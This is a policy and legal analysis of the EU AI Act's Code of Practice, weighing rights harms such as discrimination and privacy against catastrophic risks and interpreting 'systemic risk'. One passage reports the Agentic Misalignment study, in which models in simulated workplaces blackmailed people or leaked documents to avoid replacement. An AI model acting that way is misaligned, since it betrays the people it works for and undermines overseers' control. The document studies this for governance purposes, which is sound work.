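On the sixth, Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues traced the Act's explanation of systemic risk to a code of conduct that the G7 agreed in its Hiroshima process. That code mentions harmful bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy by name. This is good evidence that governments and the EU's lawmakers had these harms in mind, but it doesn't show that they wanted every company to assess them in the same way as weapons risks.

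The signatories also answered three arguments for the shorter list. One was that the Code should make compliance easy by following the safety frameworks many companies already used. They replied that only one of the frameworks the chairs had cited made a serious attempt to cover human rights and child sexual abuse content. Meta and Google left bias and discrimination out of theirs. A Code based on company practice would therefore have the same gaps. The signatories also rejected the claims that rights risks are better dealt with downstream and that a systemic risk must result from high-impact capabilities, citing a letter from lawmakers who had negotiated the Act.

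One signatory, the Ada Lovelace Institute, was more positive when speaking for itself. It thought the drafters had diluted the safeguards and narrowed the range of risks, but it called the third draft "significant progress" overall and welcomed tighter rules on when companies could avoid outside assessment.

### The evidence behind the claim

The best-known study in the debate was *Dialect Prejudice Predicts AI Decisions About People's Character, Employability, and Criminality* by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues (2024). They gave language models short texts in African American English and in standard American English, without mentioning race, and asked what the writers were like, what jobs suited them and how a court should treat them. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and convicted them more often in hypothetical criminal trials (68.7% of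 the time, against 62.1% for speakers of standard American English).

The study also found that larger models understood the dialect better and showed less overt prejudice against Black people, but more covert prejudice against the dialect's speakers. CDT used this to argue that fundamental-rights risks do emerge from high-impact capabilities, because bias that gets worse as models improve can't be dismissed as a defect of weak ones. The study offers some support for this argument, but it compared models of different sizes and did not show that an advanced ability causes the bias.

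The newest model Hofmann and colleagues tested was GPT-4, so their figures describe an earlier generation. Two studies published in 2025 suggest that hidden bias persisted, though it did not always run in the same direction:

- Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues, in *Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models Still Form Biased Associations*, adapted a psychological test of unconscious bias for eight models trained to avoid prejudice. They found widespread stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health.
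- Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks, in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models realistic hiring tasks with details about the company. Interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, and the models favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Instructions to avoid bias, which had worked in simpler tests, often failed.

Companies have since replaced the models in both studies. Together, the studies support testing for discrimination in realistic conditions, since simple tests can miss it. They don't support a general claim that larger models are more prejudiced against minorities.

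The evidence on abuse imagery came from LAION-5B, a public dataset of more than five billion links to captioned images. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding 3,226 entries that he suspected were child sexual abuse material, and outside organisations confirmed many of them. Developers had used parts of the dataset to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. LAION, the German non-profit that built the dataset, withdrew it and released a cleaned version in 2024.

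Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues concluded from the case that the duty to check for such material and remove it naturally belongs with the model's provider, since often only the provider can do either. Outsiders could find the images only because the dataset was open, and most training datasets are closed. The case is weaker evidence about models with systemic risk, because training Stable Diffusion took far less computation than the Act's threshold. It shows that a fairly small model can cause this harm.

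The signatories of the joint letter based their wider claim that rights harms were real and present on the list of established harms in the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which also includes scams and unreliable answers. The report lists AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control separately, as risks for which evidence was still emerging. That supports CDT Europe's point about probability, at least for early 2025.

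CDT also observed that the experts classed privacy and environmental harms as "systemic risks". But the experts used the term in their own sense, for the wider effects of AI on society, and listed bias under malfunctions, so their categories can't settle what the Act means by "systemic risk".

### When a widespread harm becomes systemic

The main objection to the rights-focused position is that these harms can be as common and serious as the evidence suggests without being systemic. Road accidents kill many people every year, but each is a separate event, and the transport system keeps working. On this view, a thousand unfair hiring decisions are separate wrongs for discrimination law to put right, whereas a systemic risk spreads and overwhelms the institutions meant to contain it. The drafters' own description of systemic risks tends to support this view, since it stresses speed and cascading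 effects. Torchio and Goodger also warned that an overly broad definition could burden developers and hold back even low-risk models, although they too wanted a later revision of the Code to add discrimination.

The rights-focused groups replied that the scale at which people use a model changes the nature of the harm. CDT argued that models in the top class amplify existing risks because so many applications rely on them. The Ada Lovelace Institute compared general-purpose models to car engines, for which regulators set safety standards rather than relying only on checks of each car.

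The reply is strongest for discrimination. When a thousand employers each have their own prejudices, an applicant rejected by one may still find work with another. If they all use screening tools built on one model, the same applicant can be rejected everywhere for the same reason. No single employer will see the pattern, and only the model's provider is well placed to fix its cause. Privacy is similar, because if a model has memorised someone's personal details, every product built on it may reveal them.

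CSAM and NCII fit less well, since someone usually makes each image deliberately. The problem with them is volume, because models make such images easy to produce. CDT Europe cited warnings that AI-generated material could overwhelm the authorities who protect children, which would be a systemic failure even by the narrower standard.

Scale therefore answers much of the objection, and it fits the parts of the Act's definition of systemic risk that cover significant impact through a model's reach and the capacity to spread across the value chain. But scale alone doesn't satisfy the definition's opening phrase, which ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities. The findings that hidden bias and memorisation increase with model size help to meet that requirement for discrimination and privacy. For abuse imagery, the LAION-5B case is evidence against meeting it, because much weaker models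 can produce such imagery too.

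## The case for concentrating on mass harm and loss of control

The argument for a short mandatory list of risks is that a few harms need checks before a model's release because nobody can put them right afterwards. An applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool can go to court, and the provider can retrain its model, but there is no comparable remedy for an engineered pandemic. Someone can hold this position and still accept that biased hiring tools do systemic harm and that discrimination and leaks of personal data are serious.

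### What safety organisations valued in the list

The final text kept the third draft's four mandatory risks: cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, welcomed them as a common minimum in a talk in August 2025. In *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025) complained that companies had been "cherry picking", with some testing for persuasion and others for cyberattack. He knew of no company, except perhaps Google DeepMind, that had covered all the usual risks.

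Henry Papadatos, who submitted feedback during the drafting, gave examples of gaps in companies' safety frameworks in *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Anthropic's framework did not address manipulation and lacked comprehensive measures against cyberattack, while Meta's omitted loss of control.

Campos also valued the duty to write scenarios. Apart from Meta, companies had almost never publicly described the attacks or accidents they worried about, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a company's danger threshold was sensible.

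Both pieces appeared after drafting ended, so they show what Campos and Papadatos liked about the result, which may differ from what they had asked for. The Future of Life Institute's stated goal is also inconclusive. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, describes it as reducing "large-scale risks", which could include discrimination as easily as weapons.

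### Why mass harm might come first

The most obvious reason is severity, because a very large harm can outweigh a much more likely one. A hypothetical event with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of killing a million people has the same expected annual death toll as one certain to kill a thousand people every year. Campos wanted companies to make rough estimates of this kind, such as a 1% to 10% chance that someone uses a model to kill more than a thousand people. Papadatos pointed to aviation, where the US regulator accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single plane.

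Nobody has probabilities for AI as firm as those for aviation. If the chance in the invented example is one in a million, the expected toll falls from a thousand deaths a year to one. CDT Europe had this weakness in mind when it objected to "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood".

The best answer to CDT Europe is the argument for precaution. A regulator who ranks risks by how often they have occurred will rank every new kind of disaster last until it happens. The final Code adopts this reasoning. In its preamble, which Zacherl reproduces, signatories recognise the precautionary principle, especially where the science does not yet allow a complete assessment of a risk. They also accept that they should extrapolate from current trends in research and adoption when identifying risks.

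A second reason is irreversibility, which applies especially to loss of control. When a model turns out to be biased, its provider can change or withdraw it. After a loss of control, people can no longer reliably do either. But harms to fundamental rights can be permanent too, as when a victim of sexual deepfakes may never get every copy removed.

Catastrophic risks and risks to fundamental rights differ clearly in how many people it takes to cause the harm. Discrimination through hiring tools builds up gradually, which gives regulators some time to notice, while one small group might be enough to carry out a biological attack. Safeguards that stop almost every would-be attacker can still fail, because one successful attack is enough to cause mass harm, and a disease can spread faster than a government can respond.

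These reasons are much weaker for manipulation than for the other three mandatory risks. Manipulation can be slow, and its effects are often hard to separate from those of ordinary advertising or politics. It is on the list more because the Act aims to protect democracy and models are becoming more persuasive than because it resembles a catastrophe such as a pandemic.

### A gap in other laws

When the chairs shortened the mandatory list, they argued that other EU laws could deal better with some of the omitted risks. The same argument supports concentrating on weapons and loss of control. The EU has a data protection regulation and laws against discrimination, but apart from the AI Act it has no law of similar reach that makes a company check whether its model could help someone produce a nerve agent or could escape its operators' control.

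Treaties ban chemical and biological weapons, and governments punish hacking, but these rules bind the states and people who would build the weapons or carry out the attacks. They do little to make an AI company test its model beforehand. Article 55 requires such testing, which is a good reason to use it for these harms even if the other laws protect fundamental rights less well than the chairs assumed.

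Papadatos noted that the Act covers only models placed on the EU market, so the Code does not apply to a model that a company trains and uses solely for its own AI research. Papadatos called this a crucial gap because such models are a significant source of loss-of-control risk.

### Building on company frameworks

AI companies had been writing policies on catastrophic risks for about a year before the drafting began. The first appeared in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one. Four more joined later, and twelve companies had policies in place by December 2025. All the policies that METR studied in August 2024 used capability thresholds, which closely resemble the Code's risk tiers.

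The chairs relied on this work in an explainer that accompanied the third draft. *Civil society's urgent warning* quotes them as wanting to make compliance "as easy as possible" through a kind of safety framework that many companies already used. The explainer cited frameworks from Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI.

In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), including Campos, examined how much of the third draft had a precedent. For each of the draft's safety and security measures, they searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies for relevant passages. They found passages from at least five companies for most measures.

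That is useful evidence that the draft was workable, but weaker evidence that companies were already doing what it required, since a company's policy may commit it to less than the matching measure does, and the company may not follow it. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve frameworks and found many commitments too vague to tell whether a company had kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice of its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median.

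Companies can also rewrite a voluntary policy when it becomes inconvenient. Campos recalled that Anthropic removed insider threats from one of its security standards ten days before it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic attributed the change to a new view of the risk. Campos thought this might be partly true, but suspected that the company was also not ready to meet the old standard.

The joint letter's signatories objected that these frameworks mostly left out rights harms. They cited a list of hazards for general-purpose models, drawn up by the engineering consortium MLCommons, as proof that identifying hazards was practical. One signatory, the Ada Lovelace Institute, nevertheless saw "considerable value" in turning company practices into a shared standard.

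The signatories had the stronger argument, as the safety organisations' own reasoning helps to show. If the Code should follow existing practice, discrimination can stay off the mandatory list because most companies left it out. But Meta had left out loss of control and Anthropic had left out manipulation, and Campos and Papadatos praised the Code for making companies cover these risks anyway. By that reasoning, a gap in company practice is a reason to add a risk. The Code can draw on existing frameworks for ways to assess a danger, but they are a poor guide to which dangers matter.

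### Research published during the drafting

Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute led two studies that came out in November 2024, while participants were responding to the first draft. Both covered harms to fundamental rights as well as catastrophic harms.

Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) reviewed academic literature for *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. They tested two sets of search terms on three databases and kept the set that returned a higher share of relevant papers (about 25%, against 13%). Three reviewers then screened 1,781 documents by title and abstract, and settled disagreements by discussion. They selected 86 documents, from which they drew 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 sources of risk.

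The categories included control, security, warfare (which covered CBRN weapons), discrimination, fundamental rights, democracy and the environment. The search terms had leaned towards catastrophe, with phrases such as "existential risk" and "catastrophic harm" alongside "systemic risk" and "societal harm". Discrimination and fundamental rights still emerged as separate categories, although none of the search terms mentioned discrimination or rights.

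The review can't show which risks deserve priority, because Uuk and colleagues listed the categories alphabetically and deliberately did not judge how plausible each one was. But they did find that systemic risks rarely have a single source and tend to accumulate, which fits badly with the catastrophe-focused case. The second and third drafts had stressed speed and harm that a few people could cause.

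The second study, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024), surveyed 76 experts on 27 measures for reducing risk. The experts worked on AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, CBRN risks, or discrimination and bias. They rated how well each measure would work against four kinds of harm: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, CBRN risks, and harmful bias and discrimination. They could also mark a measure as technically infeasible.

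Eight measures stood out. The middle column gives the lowest and highest share of experts who agreed that a measure would reduce risk, across the four kinds of harm.

| Measure | Agreed it would be effective | Thought it feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% | 98% |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% | 99% |
| Independent audits before release | 62–87% | 98% |
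| Outside review of a company's testing procedures | 63–83% | 97% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% | 99% |
| Risk committees, risk officers and similar governance | 59–79% | 99% |
| Filtering a model's inputs and outputs | 51–84% | 98% |
| Third-party red lines that halt development or release | 51–78% | 97% |

More than half of the experts backed each of these measures for every kind of harm, including bias and discrimination. This weakens the argument, which either side could make, that attention to one kind of risk must take attention away from the other. An incident-reporting system or an independent audit can cover both. Some of the work would still grow with each added risk, because a test for biological knowledge doesn't measure whether a model discriminates in hiring.

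The survey measured expert opinion, not results. Uuk and colleagues asked the experts to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that competent regulators oversaw it. Only 8% of the experts came from industry. One co-author, Rishi Bommasani, was a vice-chair of the working group on transparency and copyright. The work had started before his involvement in the Code, and Uuk and colleagues describe the two as unrelated.

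### Hugging Face's objection

Hugging Face, a company that runs a large platform for sharing AI models and datasets, took part in the drafting. Its *EU AI Act* (2024), published that December, criticised the first draft for favouring "remote and speculative risks" over likelier ones. Its researchers thought large-scale harm was most likely to happen unintentionally, through companies putting immature AI into critical services, where it would fail in many places at once. They compared this to the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, when a faulty software update disrupted computers around the world.

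They went through the six risks in the first draft and found fault with each:

- CBRN risks were still remote, according to recent research.
- Loss of control had no clear definition and no account of how the harm would come about.
- Automated AI research was at most something that could make other risks worse.
- Manipulation depended too much on context for anyone to measure or prevent it by examining a model alone.
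- Cyber offence and discrimination had a firmer basis in known harms, but it was unclear how to connect either of them to measurable features of a model.

Hugging Face wanted more attention to documented harms, but it doubted that testing a model in isolation could reveal much about discrimination. It proposed grouping risks by how they arise instead. One category covered AI that companies deploy inappropriately in critical settings, including the combined effect of biases from many uses of one model. Others covered information security at scale and abuse that AI makes cheaper. Independent researchers would lead the study of these risks, and developers would supply the information.

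The researchers also suspected that the list reflected the interests of large developers, whose safety policies already concentrated on these topics. Large companies could afford elaborate tests for poorly defined dangers, but small open-source developers, which depend on shared methods and published evidence, could not. Hugging Face had its own interest in this, since many such developers use its platform.

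Hugging Face's position hardened after the third draft. In *EU AI Act* (2025), published in March, it accepted cyber offence as a concrete risk with plausible scenarios, but wanted the other three mandatory risks moved to the secondary list, at least until the Code's next review in about two years. It called loss of control "closer to a science-fiction scenario" and dismissed the research the chairs had cited for it, most of which came from AI companies. It argued that these companies profit when their models look powerful, and that they reveal too little about how they trained them.

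The chairs had tried to reassure small developers by saying that only 5 to 15 companies would face the systemic-risk rules. Hugging Face was unconvinced, because small teams were increasingly building models that matched the best ones. Its complaint about cost is easier to defend than its complaint about speculation, because even a well-founded duty can favour companies with large budgets.

### The evidence since then

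The claim that CBRN risks were remote soon became harder to defend. In March 2025, Hugging Face cited a study which found that current language models and biological design tools posed no immediate risk. Ten weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people make such weapons. Anthropic's caution doesn't prove that the model was dangerous, but it shows that CBRN risk had become a practical concern before the Code was finished.

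Newer evidence on loss of control has some of the weaknesses that Hugging Face described. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues, working with Anthropic, placed 16 models from several companies in simulated workplaces. Some models blackmailed people or leaked documents when this looked like the only way to avoid being replaced or achieve their goal. The researchers had designed the situations to leave few other options, and they knew of no such case in real use.

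The models acted against the wishes of the people they were working for. The researchers could still stop the models, so this was not loss of control in the Code's sense, but the Code lists misalignment with human intent among the ways loss of control might begin.

The experiment also supports part of Hugging Face's objection, because the models' behaviour depended on the situation the researchers had put them in. Context therefore matters for catastrophic risks as much as for discrimination. The final Code partly addresses this. According to its preamble, in Zacherl's copy, companies should consider the software around a model and the computing power available to it, as far as they can foresee them.

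Results like these are a reason to make companies test for loss of control before any harm occurs. They are much weaker evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, and they have no bearing on whether the drafters should have removed discrimination from the mandatory list.

### Where the groups overlapped

The joint letter on rights, whose signatories included the safety groups The Future Society and Pour Demain, did not ask the Commission to remove any catastrophic risk in exchange for adding rights harms. It argued that a list that included loss of control but omitted rights harms would mislead companies about their duties.

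The letter's signatories also wanted companies to investigate their models and discover risks. Campos raised a similar concern from the safety side, criticising companies for choosing a few risks in advance and testing only for those. One example was in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its instructions. Nobody had predicted it, and it changed what an attacker could do with a model. An open-ended search for unexpected risks might find a new form of bias as well as a new route to a weapon.

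As chair of both a working group on the Code and the International AI Safety Report, Yoshua Bengio also connects the two concerns. The report covers both kinds of harm, but Bengio and the other safety and security chairs and vice-chairs published a statement with the final Code, available on Zacherl's site, urging the Commission to apply the systemic-risk duties only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". A person can take bias seriously and still think the Act's systemic-risk duties are meant for other risks.

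That statement, from the Code's drafters, is the closest safety experts came to arguing for keeping rights harms off the mandatory list. Neither Campos nor Papadatos argued for demoting discrimination, privacy or sexual-abuse imagery. Hugging Face called for demoting CBRN, manipulation and loss of control instead. However, participants gave much of their feedback through surveys and meetings, so some safety organisation may have asked privately for a shorter list.

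## Does a systemic risk have to come from a model's most advanced capabilities?

One of the chairs' two reasons for cutting the mandatory list to four risks was legal. They wanted to include only risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, the phrase that opens the Act's definition of systemic risk. If every systemic risk must meet that condition, the chairs had grounds for leaving out harms that weaker models cause just as easily. Otherwise, Article 55 already required providers to assess harms that the third draft let them rule out.

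### The two readings of Article 3(65)

The narrow reading, which the chairs adopted, goes as follows:

1. Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models.
2. Under Article 3(64), those are the capabilities of the most advanced models.
3. A risk is therefore systemic only if it comes from what the most advanced models can do. It must also have a significant impact and be able to spread across the value chain.
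4. Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks and no others.
5. A provider can therefore leave out a harm that weaker models cause equally well, however serious the harm is.

On the broad reading, capabilities help to decide which models the rules cover, and they drop out after that:

1. Article 51 and Annex XIII settle which models fall under the stricter rules. A model can qualify through its capabilities or through its impact, including its number of users.
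2. A model that qualifies is, in the Act's terms, a model "with systemic risk".
3. Article 3(65) lists the harms that matter, with harm to fundamental rights among them.
4. Article 55 requires the provider to assess systemic risks that stem from the model's development, release or use.
5. The provider must therefore assess the model for every kind of harm on the list, without first showing that each one comes from an advanced capability.

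CDT objected that, under the narrow reading, a model has to cross the threshold for the stricter rules and then each risk has to pass a separate capabilities test. It considered the second test unnecessary because the threshold should already predict systemic risk. It cited recital 111, in the Act's explanatory preamble, which calls for thresholds that are "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and "associated systemic risk". But a threshold can predict that a model poses some systemic risk without showing which risks it poses.

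### The negotiators' letter

In March 2025, eight people who had negotiated the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen in support of the broad reading. Seven of them had negotiated for the European Parliament and came from four political groups, ranging from the centre-right to the Greens.

| Signatory | Role in the negotiations |
|---|---|
| Brando Benifei (Socialists and Democrats) | Rapporteur |
| Axel Voss (European People's Party) | Shadow rapporteur, civil liberties committee; rapporteur, legal affairs committee |
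| Deirdre Clune (European People's Party) | Shadow rapporteur, internal market committee |
| Svenja Hahn (Renew) | Shadow rapporteur, internal market committee |
| Kim van Sparrentak (Greens/EFA) | Shadow rapporteur, internal market committee |
| Petar Vitanov (Socialists and Democrats) | Shadow rapporteur, civil liberties committee |
| Sergey Lagodinsky (Greens/EFA) | Shadow rapporteur, civil liberties committee |
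| Carme Artigas | Represented the Council, where member-state governments sit, during Spain's presidency |

They complained that the third draft had made the assessment of risks to fundamental rights and democracy "entirely voluntary", and wrote that "this was never the intention of the trilogue agreement", the deal between Parliament and Council. If the most influential providers ignored these risks, they warned, a company might adopt more extreme political positions, make its model less reliable, or let the model assist foreign interference, election manipulation or discrimination. They thought the effects could "deeply disrupt" Europe's economy and democracy because businesses and the public increasingly rely on such models.

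"Entirely voluntary" was too strong, given the draft's selection test. The signatories objected mainly to the capabilities condition in that test. They accused the drafters of confusing the question of which models the stricter rules cover with the question of which risks the providers of those models must assess. In their view, capabilities were relevant only to the first question, and the drafters had wrongly applied them to the second.

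The signatories compared the Act with the Digital Services Act (DSA). Under the DSA, a platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU has to assess a fixed set of systemic risks, including illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections and children. These risks don't have to be specific to very large platforms. The signatories argued that, by analogy, the risks of a model in the top class are significant by nature and "do not need further narrowing on severity or significance".

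The signatories also objected on constitutional grounds. They considered it "dangerous" and "undemocratic" to narrow a law through a code of practice. In a footnote, they cited a 2012 Court of Justice ruling, C-355/10, under which only the EU legislature can adopt the essential rules on a subject and cannot delegate them. The Court annulled a Council decision on patrols at the EU's sea borders in that case. The signatories asked Virkkunen to reject the Code if necessary.

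The precedent fits the Code poorly. The decision on sea patrols had binding effects, whereas a provider can decline to sign the Code. Article 55 applies in full either way. The argument would have been stronger against a code that the Commission had approved by implementing act, which was still possible in March 2025. The argument also assumes the broad reading of Article 3(65). If that article already limits systemic risks to those specific to high-impact capabilities, the chairs did not narrow what the legislature had decided.

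The letter deserves some weight as evidence of what the negotiators meant, especially since people from rival parties signed it. It deserves less as evidence of what the Act means, because the Court interprets a law from its wording, context and purpose, and a letter that some of the negotiators wrote a year later is none of these. Only one of the eight signatories had negotiated for the Council, whose agreement the Act also needed. The signatories also did not discuss the word "specific", and they quoted the list of harms in Article 3(65) without the phrase that opens the definition.

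### What "specific" can mean

The sentence structure of Article 3(65) favours the narrow reading. The definition opens by requiring that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. It then gives two ways the risk can have a significant impact, through the models' reach or through its effects on health, safety or rights, and the opening requirement applies to both. On the broad reading, that requirement only repeats what Article 51 does when it sorts models into classes.

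The comparison with the DSA has the same weakness. The DSA lists systemic risks without giving a general definition of the term, which shows how EU legislators write when they want every company in a class to assess every listed harm. Parliament and Council knew the DSA's approach when they wrote the AI Act and worded the Act differently.

The narrow reading has its own problem with the words "or an impact" in Article 51, which let the Commission designate a model of modest ability because many people use it. On that reading, the duties on cybersecurity and incident reporting would still make sense for such a model, but there might be hardly any systemic risks to assess, even though the model was designated for its impact. The example of DeepSeek's R1 raised the same problem for the third draft.

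Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, avoid this puzzle by reading Article 3(65)'s definition of systemic risk into Article 51. In their view, a model belongs in the top class only if it has high-impact capabilities and also poses a systemic risk under that definition. However, this reading gives the words "or an impact" little effect.

Hacker and colleagues, two law professors and a philosopher, also give the most careful account of the word "specific". They distinguish three meanings:

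- **The category of risk is specific.** Only kinds of risk that weaker models do not pose at all would count. This would exclude discrimination, but also cyberattacks, disinformation and bioterrorism, because older models pose some risk of each.
- **The level of risk is specific.** A risk would count if the probability and severity of the harm, taken together, are significantly higher for the most advanced models than for weaker ones. Help with biological weapons would qualify if advanced models give an attacker much more of it.
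- **The capabilities are present in advanced models, but other models may share them.** Producing text or images would then be enough, and discrimination and false answers would easily count.

The first meaning can't be right, since it would exclude most of the mandatory list along with the rights harms. Hacker and colleagues prefer the third but conclude that the second prevails. Article 51 identifies high-impact capabilities by benchmark scores and training compute, which would be pointless if the term covered ordinary text generation.

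Their conclusion is persuasive. If "specific" refers to the level of risk, whether a harm is systemic depends on how much worse advanced models make it, not on what type of harm it is. CBRN risks are systemic because advanced models make them much worse, and discrimination is systemic if the same is true of it. A very serious harm would still fail the test if weak and strong models caused it to about the same degree.

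### The recitals and the Hiroshima code

Recital 110 is the best textual support for the broad reading. Its opening sentence states that general-purpose models could pose systemic risks that "include, but are not limited to" negative effects such as major accidents, damage to democratic processes, and the spread of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content". *CHAPTER V*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's online copy of these rules, reproduces a later passage that adds "the ways in which models can give rise to harmful bias and discrimination" and harm to privacy, alongside self-replicating models and interference with critical infrastructure.

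A supporter of the narrow reading has to explain why the legislature would name bias and privacy here if they were not systemic risks. The negotiators quoted two passages as one, with an ellipsis between them, and a supporter could answer that the later passage is weaker. It lists risks to which international approaches have found a "need to pay attention", without stating that they are systemic. This explains the mention of privacy, which appears only in the later passage, but not the mention of discriminatory content, which is in the opening sentence.

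Recital 110 is better read as giving examples of risks that can be systemic, while the article sets the conditions they must meet. The recital also mentions chemical accidents, but not every accident that involves a language model is a systemic risk. Recitals help to explain an article, but the Court won't use one to contradict the article's wording. So recital 110 shows that bias and privacy risks can be systemic, but not that they always are.

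Recital 110 also states that systemic risks increase with both a model's capabilities and its reach. CDT relied on this to argue that drafters should consider the scale of a model's impact as well as what is new about it. Hacker and colleagues cite the same sentence to support their middle position, because a risk that increases with capability is a matter of degree.

Recital 111, by contrast, contains about as direct a statement of the narrow reading as there is in the Act. Its second sentence starts from the premise that "systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities". The same sentence then treats a model as posing systemic risks if it has either high-impact capabilities or a large effect on the EU market because of its reach. The negotiators quoted only this second half. The two halves are hard to reconcile, since a model can qualify through reach alone even though the sentence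 attributes systemic risk to high capabilities. The drafters may have assumed that the most capable models would also be the most widely used.

The wording of recital 110 has a known source. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, one of whom had worked on the Act in Parliament, write that the recital comes "intentionally and almost entirely" from Action 1 of the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct. Under that action, organisations "commit to devote attention to" a series of risks. Two of the entries cover most of the disputed ground:

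- societal risks and risks to individuals and communities, such as harmful bias and discrimination, or breaches of laws on privacy and data protection;
- threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation and harm to privacy.

The Act's negotiators kept bias, disinformation and harm to privacy but left out the reference to breaking privacy and data protection law. They may have thought other EU law covered such breaches, but the omission could equally be a matter of drafting.

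The rights harms in the recital came from the Hiroshima code, and their inclusion is unlikely to be an accident, because the negotiators chose the text and edited it. CDT added that Article 56 requires codes of practice to take international approaches into account. But the phrase "devote attention to" is a weaker requirement than those in Article 55, and the capabilities condition in Article 3(65) does not come from the passages that Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues quote. The negotiators wrote that definition separately, and it doesn't quite match the list they borrowed.

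### Rights harms that grow with capability

If the narrow reading was correct, the rights-focused groups could still fall back on CDT's argument, based on the dialect study, that some rights harms grow with capability.

Hacker and colleagues reviewed the wider research on model size and bias and called the findings "mixed". Training on human or AI feedback can reduce some open biases in large models, but hidden bias seems to increase with size in some model families, including Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT. One large comparison found that bias depended heavily on the model and the context, and that larger models were not reliably fairer.

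They still concluded that large-scale discrimination is a systemic risk under the Act, even with "specific" in its middle sense. Their argument is that people use the most advanced models for more purposes and trust them more, so the same bias does more damage. This is plausible, but it depends on reach as much as on capability. A company can win users by building the best model or by putting an average one into software people already use, and the extra harm clearly comes from the model's capabilities only in the first case.

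The fallback works less well for other harms. Hacker and colleagues point out that image models well behind the frontier can produce fake nude pictures of real people, so it is hard to call that risk specific to the best models. False answers, or "hallucinations", are harder still to describe that way, because they tend to become less common as models improve. In one study they cite, the rate was 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4, both now old models. An advanced model's mistakes may be more convincing and so more harmful, an argument Hacker and colleagues call "a narrow road" to counting hallucinations as systemic.

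Even a strict version of the narrow reading would not have forced the chairs to demote discrimination. Under Article 56, codes should cover at least the duties in the Act, and signing is voluntary, so the chairs could have included a risk whose legal status was doubtful. They would then have been asking signatories to do more than the law might require, at a time when the Commission wanted companies to sign. That is a respectable policy reason for demoting discrimination.

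### One model under both readings

Suppose rental agencies across the EU use assistants built on the same model to rank applicants for flats. The model is in the top class, and it ranks people with foreign-sounding names below equally suitable applicants.

On the broad reading, the provider must assess and reduce the risk because the rules cover the model, discrimination harms a fundamental right, and the fault can spread through every assistant built on the model. The duty applies even if an older model would have done the same.

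On the narrow reading, the provider has to compare its model with weaker ones, and the answer depends on what it counts. Take some invented figures:

| | Older, weaker model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Applications ranked each year | 1 million | 50 million |
| Share of applicants it wrongly marks down | 6% | 4% |
| Applicants wrongly marked down each year | 60,000 | 2 million |

The new model does 33 times as much harm in total even though its error rate is lower, so the whole increase comes from wider use. Because the model is fairer on each application, a provider could conclude that the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities. But if agencies switched because it can read documents in every EU language and deal with applicants unaided, its capabilities caused the increase and the risk arguably qualifies, though it probably doesn't if they switched because the model came free with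 their office software.

In a variant of this case, the new model can guess an applicant's ethnic background from their writing, which the older model could not do, and it marks people down on that basis. The discrimination then comes from an advanced capability, so the risk meets the condition on any sensible version of the narrow reading.

The applicants suffer the same harm in all of these cases, but the cause differs, and establishing it takes tests on several models and data about how customers use them. Under the third draft, the provider did this work itself, despite its obvious interest in the result. The narrow reading may be the better interpretation of the Act, but it is much harder to apply to discrimination than to nerve agents, where evaluators can test directly how much more help a new model gives.

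### The Commission's guidelines and later scholarship

The European Commission gave its view in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on 18 July, eight days after the final Code. According to Hacker and colleagues, two paragraphs of the guidelines assume that high-impact capabilities are specific or unique to the most advanced models and do not include the general ability to generate content. That rules out the simplest argument for the broad reading. The final Code takes the same position and lists a link to high-impact capabilities among the "essential characteristics" of a systemic risk.

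The guidelines don't settle which risks qualify as systemic. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*, a law firm's client alert, notes that the Commission gave indicative criteria but no exhaustive list or method for determining a model's systemic risk. The Commission also hasn't always described the concept in the same way. Its questions and answers describe systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models or from "other models that have an equivalent impact". This explanation cites Article 3(65), but it refers to the kind of model and does not mention a risk being specific to capabilities. A provider that relied on it alone could easily adopt the broad reading.

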